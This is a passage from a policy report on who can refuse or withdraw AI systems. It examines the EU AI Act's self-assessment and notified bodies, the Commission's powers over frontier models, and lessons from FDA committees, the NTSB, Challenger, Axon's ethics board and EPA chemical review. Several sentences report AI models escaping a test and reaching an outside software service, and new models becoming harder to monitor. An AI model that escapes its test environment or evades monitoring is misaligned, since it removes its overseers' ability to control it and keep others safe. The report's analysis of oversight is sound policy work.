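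Even the disclosure laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to discourage state AI rules that conflict with his administration's lighter approach. The order also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would override state laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order alone cannot repeal a state statute.

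The table applies the three tests to these arrangements. It leaves out the August framework, whose terms are secret.

| Arrangement | Who decides on release? | If officials object | If officials are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Developer | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead |
| Executive Order 14409, as written | Developer | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead after at most 30 days of early access |
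| The request about GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, formally | OpenAI limited the release | OpenAI waited |
| The June 12 export controls | Anthropic at first, then Commerce for foreign users | Access stops, in practice for everyone | The model stays available |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Developer | Release may go ahead, with fines for breaking disclosure rules | Release may go ahead |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer, within a legal prohibition | The attorney general may ask a court to stop it | Release may go ahead, but the prohibition still applies |

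The June 12 controls worked because Anthropic could still switch Fable 5 off. If the company had published the weights on June 9, people around the world would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived.

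## Can anyone refuse an AI system under EU law?

The US government had to stretch export law to take Fable 5 off the market. The EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly allows officials to have a frontier model withdrawn. The Act also requires some AI systems to have a certificate from an outside assessor before they are sold, and the assessor must refuse it if a system does not meet the requirements. But frontier models do not need a certificate, and neither do most systems the Act classes as high-risk.

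### What high-risk systems must do

The Act borrows its method from EU product safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, either the maker or an outside body carries out the assessment.

Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

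The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data and check them for bias, and keep technical documentation. The system must log its operation, come with instructions, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The maker must also have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

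Makers do not have to comply with any of this yet. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

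### A hiring tool that its maker assesses

Suppose a company makes a tool that ranks job applications. The tool is high-risk because employment is on the Annex III list. For every heading on that list except biometrics, the maker uses a procedure called internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (European Commission, *Article 43*). A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

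Internal control consists of three checks, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*:

1. The maker verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match that documentation.

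The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that many European products carry, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling it.

Suppose the maker's tests find that the tool ranks women slightly below equally qualified men. The Act requires measures against bias but sets no numerical limit on how much may remain. The maker has to decide whether it has done enough, and it loses sales if it decides it hasn't. Nobody outside the company has to see that decision before employers start using the tool.

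Under EU law, nobody can refuse a hiring tool before it goes on sale, but each country's market surveillance authorities can act afterwards. They can demand the documentation, order the maker to correct the tool, or have it taken off the market.

### A facial recognition system that needs a certificate

A system that identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database may need an outside assessment before it reaches the market. Once harmonised standards, the official technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements, are ready, a maker that applies them in full can either assess the system itself, which is called internal control, or use an outside assessor, called a notified body. The maker must use a notified body if it applies only some of the standards, or if neither the standards nor the Commission's substitute specifications exist.

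When a notified body is involved, it examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can get full access to the training and test data if it needs it. It can also demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the maker's do not satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable means of checking have failed.

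If the system meets the requirements, the notified body must issue a certificate but can attach conditions. Otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the maker must retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the maker periodically and decides whether any important change to the system requires a new assessment.

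The notified body's approval is a permit, since a system cannot be sold until the body decides, and Annex VII sets no deadline after which it is approved by default. The permit is narrow, because the body may refuse only a system that fails the Act's requirements. If a facial recognition system meets them, the body cannot refuse it on the grounds that the remaining risk is too high or the technology is undesirable.

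Makers choose and pay their notified body, which gives the body a commercial reason to be lenient. But a maker cannot submit the same application to several bodies at once. If the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, the maker has no choice of body, because a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Lawmakers kept outside assessment narrow partly because notified bodies, the organisations that certify products, had little experience with AI. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

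### Frontier models need no approval

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission can learn of a model long before its release, but the notification is not a request for permission.

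Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must also evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. None of these duties involves an outside assessor who could refuse the model, and nobody outside the company has to approve the release of a frontier model in the EU.

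A frontier model can still become part of a high-risk system. If the hiring company in the example built its tool on a frontier model, it would have to assess how the tool treats job applicants, but not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Product | Who assesses it before sale | Can an outsider refuse it? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Its maker | No | December 2, 2027 |
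| Remote biometric system, standards applied in full | Its maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers | Only if the maker goes to a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Remote biometric system, standards missing or applied in part | A notified body | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | Usually | August 2, 2028 |
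| Frontier model | Its developer | No | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

### What developers promise in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much. Developers can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, and its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. A developer that does not sign has to show compliance another way.

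Before releasing a model or making a significant update, a signatory to the code identifies the systemic risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, judged that this went far beyond industry practice at the time. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. The code also lists restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model as possible responses.

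Signatories have therefore promised not to release a model with unacceptable risks. But under the fourth commitment, as published by the Future of Life Institute, they set the criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether the model meets them, and decide whether to proceed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code, works this way.

The code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for a model that the developer can show to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and one for a developer that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A shortage of evaluators therefore does not delay a release, and those who do take part test the model but do not approve it.

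The promise still has more legal weight than the one developers made in Seoul in 2024, which nobody can enforce. A signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way to show that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission can fine it for breaking the Act.

### The power to withdraw a model

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It has four main powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, summarises:

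- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or have experts do so, and demand the access they need.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to meet its obligations, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

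The Commission can demand additional safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Before issuing any order, it will normally hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The Commission can therefore set conditions on a model, but only after some time and effort.

It is less clear whether the Commission could also stop a release beforehand. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If so, it could perhaps keep a model off the market by using its power to restrict availability. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased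 models. He called the Act product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market.

Even on the most generous reading, this would be a veto under which silence counts as consent, because a developer could release any model that the AI Office had not noticed or finished evaluating.

The Commission can order a model withdrawn only from the EU market, so a person elsewhere could still use it to plan an attack on Europe. Downloaded copies of open weights would also remain. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could respond by shutting down the model and switching to another. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so an order against one version could be out of date before it took effect.

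### The first four months of enforcement

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, before the requests went out, and further incidents involving its agents became public in September. On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

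OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

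On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of early December, the Commission had not announced an order to restrict, withdraw or recall any frontier model.

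An investigation would test whether the Act applies before a model is released. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the incidents because the models were still in testing. The Commission maintains that a developer's duties to assess and reduce risk run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can do little about harm from an unreleased model. If the Commission is right, it can fine a developer for poor safeguards during internal use, although ordering a model's withdrawal from the market would be pointless before its release.

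### Can later enforcement make up for self-assessment?

Developers who assess their own models have a reason to pass them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that under the EU's rules for frontier models, developers also partly define the terms on which the AI Office judges them. They decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. An official who checks a developer against its own criteria may therefore find full compliance even when the criteria are weak.

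In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups say that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter, supported by members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, calls for the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results.

The main reply is that self-assessment is only the first stage. A developer or maker that signs a false declaration risks a fine and losing its market, and the documentation it must prepare gives investigators a place to start. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Self-assessment avoids making thousands of mostly harmless products wait for a small number of assessors.

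The threat's effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a maker of hiring tools with annual sales of €300 million could save €3 million by skipping a proper bias test and the retraining that would follow. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of annual sales, whichever is higher, so this company would face at most €15 million. If the fine were the only penalty, it would deter the company only if the chance of receiving it were above 20%. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, so in practice the chance would have to be higher. The risk of having to withdraw the tool would also deter the company, but rejected applicants seldom learn that software was to blame, so few may complain.

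Member states have been slow to prepare for this work. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Omnibus gives them until December 2027 to catch up. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

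The AI Office also depends on developers to tell it when something goes wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act requires. The public learned of the episode in September, when researchers published an account.

For hiring tools, later enforcement could be a reasonable substitute for approval. Regulators can compare how a tool treated thousands of applicants, and a court can award compensation to people it treated unfairly. Later enforcement is a much weaker substitute for a frontier model that could help cause a mass-casualty attack, because neither a recall nor a fine would undo the damage. Yet the Act requires an outside assessment for some facial recognition systems but not for the release of a frontier model.

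## What has purely advisory review achieved in other fields?

Reviewers of frontier AI are too new to have much of a record. In other fields, reviewers who can only advise have decades of recorded votes and recommendations, which decision-makers have mostly followed. Cases where the decision-maker did not want the advice are rarer, but they are more relevant to the release of a dangerous model.

### Drug advisory committees

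The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. It can first ask an advisory committee, made up mainly of outside experts, to vote on the evidence. The vote does not bind the agency.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) uses the minutes of 409 committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021 to compare votes with the FDA's later decisions. The FDA acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that the researchers could match to a decision.

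That figure makes the committees look more influential than they may be. Most votes on new drugs were favourable, so an agency that approved everything would still have agreed with 71% of them. Votes against approval are a better test, and the result changes with time:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in agreement one year later | FDA in agreement by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
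| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later count leaves out eight votes that the committees superseded at a second meeting.

A third of the drugs that a committee voted against eventually reached the market. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 700 days after an unfavourable vote, compared with 74 days after a favourable one. Some companies may have used that time to gather better evidence, in which case the FDA was not really overruling the committee. For six drugs, the committee changed its mind at a second meeting. More often, the FDA approved the drug without consulting the committee again, so it is unclear whether the new evidence would have satisfied the members who had objected. For two drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the committee had advised waiting for the results of a trial, but the FDA approved the drug before the results were available.

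Even close agreement between the FDA and its advisers does not prove influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the FDA, or may just predict what it was going to do anyway. The FDA may also set up a committee in a way that favours the answer it wants, or it can decline to consult one. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

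The most notorious disagreement was over aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The committee voted almost unanimously against it in November 2020, but the FDA approved it the following June. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of votes described above. The decision caused outrage partly because such approvals are rare. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a count of only six approvals against a committee's vote from 2017 to 2022.

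The FDA kept the approval in place. But Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The committee had failed to convince the FDA, but its doubts were on the public record when Medicare decided whether to pay for the drug.

These committees advise the FDA, which can itself refuse a drug. An earlier study described in RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* found the agency more conservative overall than its experts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company that wants to sell the product, so an 88% rate of agreement at the FDA is a poor guide to how often a developer would follow its advisers.

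### Accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent future ones. Its recommendations go to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and to manufacturers and operators, but it cannot order anyone to follow them.

By the end of 2006, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had issued more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967, and recipients had implemented 82% of them, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2007). The rate barely changed for two decades, ranging from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.5% in 1999, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009).

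The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but they are hard to ignore without anyone noticing. At least some regulators must respond by law, including the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, as its *NTSB Safety Recommendations* acknowledges. The board then classifies each response as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

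Advisory recommendations can take many years to resolve. In December 1995, an American Airlines jet hit a mountain ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing about 160 people. The crash led the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to recommend that aviation charts show terrain more clearly. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* lists this among the recommendations resolved only in the second half of 2006, about eleven years after the crash. Such a recommendation counts as a success in an acceptance rate, although pilots flew with the old charts in the meantime.

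Broad, expensive recommendations are adopted less readily than narrow ones. The board wanted charter airlines to have safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks. Pimentel, an aviation journalist, reported that the FAA kept these voluntary while it studied whether a mandate was feasible. It made them compulsory only in 2024. Maintenance procedures for a single type of seaplane changed much faster after a 2022 crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, an example in NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. The board also keeps a "Most Wanted List" of improvements it considers especially important. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB* reports that after about a year, eight recommendations on the 2021–2022 list were closed and 167 were still open. The list probably contains a disproportionate number of difficult recommendations, so this does not contradict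 the 82%, but it does suggest which recommendations make up the other 18%.

The NTSB has a great advantage over anyone reviewing an unreleased AI model, because it usually gives its advice after an accident, when nobody can say the danger is hypothetical.

### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but it does not require them to reject harmful ones. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. It held that, under the Act, the Forest Service could permit the resort after a proper study even if the local herd of mule deer disappeared.

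The law nevertheless gives opponents some power, because a court can set aside an approval if the study was inadequate. Although the review is advisory, the agency must complete it before approving a project. An agency can often avoid a full study by changing a project until its effects are no longer significant, so the prospect of delay can improve a plan even when no full study is done.

Such early changes are hard to count, so the evidence on how much the law alters projects is weak. In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law, reviewed the law's first 25 years, drawing largely on the views of people who had worked with it. The council concluded that agencies considered the consequences of their plans more carefully, but that they often started the study too late for it to be fully effective, and that some treated the document as an end in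 itself.

The threat of delay has since weakened. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study and said that a flaw in a study need not undo the approval. An agency now has less to lose if its study is thin, although its formal duty to do the study is unchanged.

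### Risk officers in banks

Bank executives and traders can profit from gambles that pay off in most years and cause enormous losses in a few. Many banks employ a chief risk officer to watch for such gambles. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, asked whether banks where these officers had more standing took fewer dangerous risks.

One study covered 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It scored each bank each year on an index built from six facts. Four were about the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with financial experience and whether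 the committee met more often than average.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as a bank's average stock market loss on the worst 5% of days in the year. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11% less tail risk during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. At the average bank, that would reduce the average loss on the worst days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a useful but modest improvement.

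It is hard to know whether the risk officers caused any of this, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer more. Some evidence supports this explanation. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 scored lower on the index in later years. One would expect banks that learned from the crisis to strengthen their controls more than other banks did, but these banks did not.

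To address this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since those changes should not reflect the bank's own appetite for risk. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk. This makes it less likely that caution fully explains the link, though banks of similar size may have had other things in common. The paper concludes only that changes in a bank's attitude to risk cannot fully explain the link.

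A further test in the paper separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. It linked the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis mainly to the board's oversight rather than the officer's relative pay. The index also measures rank and salary, not authority. Some of these officers may have been able to block a trade and others only to object, and the index does not distinguish between them.

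### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with rubber rings sealing the joints. On January 27, 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was 26°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In the coldest launch so far, the rings had been at 53°F, and soot had leaked past some of them. That evening, Thiokol advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch below 53°F.

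Thiokol's recommendation against launching Challenger was only advice, but it briefly had the force of a veto. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident records that George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. The launch could then go ahead only if Thiokol changed its mind.

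NASA's objections had some merit. Soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so temperature was evidently not the only cause. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the other engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

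Lund later said of that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was fit to fly, but this time the engineers had to show that it would fail, and they had no proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, remarked that they could not have proved it, because even on the fatal flight five of the joints held.

The burden of proof matters so much because most real doubts are enough to prevent proof that something is safe, but not enough to prove that it is unsafe. If an engineer thinks there is a one in five chance that a seal will fail, for example, a rule requiring proof that the launch is safe would stop it, while a rule requiring proof that it is unsafe would allow it. The expert testers who had doubts about GPT-4o in 2025 were in a similar position.

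The warning also never reached the launch director or three more senior officials, who all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level. He had also waived a formal launch constraint about the seals before six flights in a row, without those officials hearing of it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

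### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras that US police wear. Its AI Ethics Board, made up of twelve outside experts, had no power over the company but had some success for several years. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) attributes two of Axon's decisions to the board's influence. Axon kept facial recognition out of its cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. It had rejected some of the board's other advice.

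In spring 2022 Axon's advisory board considered a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Because it knew Axon could go ahead anyway, it also specified the controls a responsible trial would need.

Then, on May 24, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones, linked to surveillance cameras, to station in schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" Rick Smith, the chief executive, not to announce the plan before consulting the board, as the company's rules required.

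Three days later, word got out that nine of the twelve members were resigning, and Smith paused the project the same day, as Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022) reported. The threat of their departure led him to pause it after the vote and the pleading had failed.

The effect did not last. By April 2023 Axon was again calling armed robots a long-term opportunity, and that July it bought a maker of military drones. It had still not sold a Taser drone, according to The Markup. It had replaced the board with a council led by one of its own vice presidents, and the old board's reports were no longer on its website. Eventually Axon stopped following even the advice on facial recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with that technology on up to 50 officers, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing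 of Facial Recognition* (2025).

The pause also did not bind other companies, and a board that restrains only one company leaves the market open to others. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a system that a Florida high school had by October 2026, in which remote pilots can fly drones equipped with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel at an attacker.

### What resigning can and cannot do

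The resignations worked at Axon but not at the FDA, probably in part because Axon lost three quarters of its board in a day. Axon also had much less to give up. Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product", in a statement quoted by Government Fleet, and any delivery was years away. The FDA would have had to withdraw a drug it had just approved and admit a mistake.

Resigning also doesn't help an adviser who has only a few hours to act. Boisjoly could have walked out of the meeting at Thiokol, but the officials who could still stop the launch would not have known that he had left, let alone why.

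When advisers resign, the people most willing to object are no longer there the next time. The former members of Axon's advisory board kept criticising the company and published a long report in January 2023, but they had lost their early view of its plans, which they had considered one of the main benefits of serving. A threat to resign avoids this loss if the decision-maker gives way. The threat is most believable when many members make it together, and most useful while plans are still easy to change.

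### When deciders followed the advice

Advice worked best where the decision-maker already wanted roughly what the adviser wanted, as theories of advice predict. The FDA and its committees both want drugs that work, and the FDA suffers when it approves one that doesn't. Axon's ethics board thought the company should serve the communities that police patrol, but Axon's customers were the police. The board and the company were able to agree on facial recognition for six years, but not on a product that the chief executive personally believed in.

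Advisory review also worked better when objections were public and someone had to answer them. Recipients of NTSB recommendations know that any they leave unanswered will stay open under their name, and the FDA's committees vote in public. Thiokol's engineers objected in a private call, and the people who relayed the result left out most of the objection.

Advisers found it easier to obtain a delay than a permanent refusal. Most drugs that received a negative vote were still off the market a year later, but by 2022 a third of them were on it. The drone project paused and then resumed. A delay can be enough if someone uses it to gather evidence or fix the product, but it achieves little if the sponsor waits for the protest to die down.

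Even correct advice was fragile when the advisers depended on the people they advised. Thiokol's managers wanted to keep NASA as a customer. Axon could end its ethics board's role and appoint a more agreeable board, and the FDA can hold fewer advisory committee meetings. The NTSB, by contrast, gets its authority to investigate from Congress, so it does not need an invitation from the people it criticises.

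A law could give AI reviewers some of these advantages without giving them a veto. It could guarantee their access, require a public answer to each recommendation, and make the developer show that a release is safe instead of making the reviewer show that it is dangerous. Making a developer want what the reviewer wants would be harder. At Thiokol and Axon, the advisers objected to something the decider badly wanted, and no accident had yet proved them right. The decider went ahead at first in both cases, though Axon still had years to reconsider and NASA had one night.

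## What happens when a regulator can set terms but can seldom refuse?

Unlike Thiokol's engineers and Axon's ethics board, the US agencies that regulate chemicals and medicines can issue binding orders and take products off the market. But for decades their strongest powers were so slow to use, or so hard to justify in court, that the agencies mostly had to bargain with the companies they regulated.

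### Ninety days to object to a new chemical

In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The law covered most industrial chemicals but not medicines, food or pesticides. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. If EPA took no action in that time, the company could start.

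Before Congress changed the law in 2016, EPA reached a formal decision on only about 20% of submissions, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA screened every notice and picked out the worrying ones for a fuller review, but it had little evidence to screen. The law did not require companies to test a new chemical, and GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year.

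EPA therefore used computer models to compare each new molecule with similar ones already tested. It believed the models raised false alarms more often than they missed dangers, though it had not fully validated them. EPA also relied on each company's estimate of how much it would make and for what purpose, but these estimates were not binding. Once the 90 days were over, the company could make far more of the chemical or sell it for other uses, unless EPA had issued a separate rule requiring a new notice.

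EPA could still impose conditions. If it lacked the information to judge a chemical that might be dangerous, or that many people would be exposed to, it could limit or prohibit production until the company supplied data. By 2005 its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. EPA ordered workplace controls or testing for over 1,200. Companies withdrew their notices for over 1,600 more, sometimes after EPA told them it was planning restrictions. An EPA official told GAO that some companies gave up because they doubted that sales would cover the cost of the tests. A demand for data could thus have the same effect as a refusal, although some companies may have had other reasons to withdraw.

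### Why asbestos stayed on the market

About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979. The law presumed these were acceptable and didn't require anyone to show that they were safe or EPA to check.

Before EPA could order tests on one of the 62,000 chemicals, it needed enough evidence to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. A testing rule took two to ten years to complete. By 2005 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of these chemicals and had itself reviewed about 2% of the 62,000.

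Restricting a chemical was even harder. EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable after weighing the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the cost to the economy. Then it had to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. It also had to support the rule with substantial evidence, a stricter standard than courts usually apply to regulations.

Asbestos, a mineral that resists fire and causes lung cancer, seemed a good candidate for a ban. EPA spent ten years on the rule and reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the ban back to the agency.

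The court ranked the law's remedies by severity, with labels among the mildest and a total ban the most severe. EPA had to start with the mildest remedy, calculate its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if the milder one was inadequate. But EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation and no asbestos. It had not calculated how many lives stricter workplace rules would save, because it believed that no level of exposure was safe. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that the agency "bears a heavier burden" when it bans a product than when it regulates one.

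Some of the court's criticisms were fair. EPA estimated that the whole ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA had also refused to assess the danger of likely substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer. Although asbestos can take decades to kill, EPA had counted only the lives saved in the first 13 years. It then used the uncounted lives to justify the cost.

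A better analysis might have saved much of the ban, but the court's method greatly increased the work required. An agency comparing five remedies for each of thirty products needs 150 estimates of costs and benefits, and an opponent can attack any of them. According to Rothschild (2024), EPA never again used the original law to seek a ban. From 1976 it restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, the last in 1990. GAO noted that by 2009 the European Union and a number of other countries had largely banned asbestos.

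### What changed in 2016

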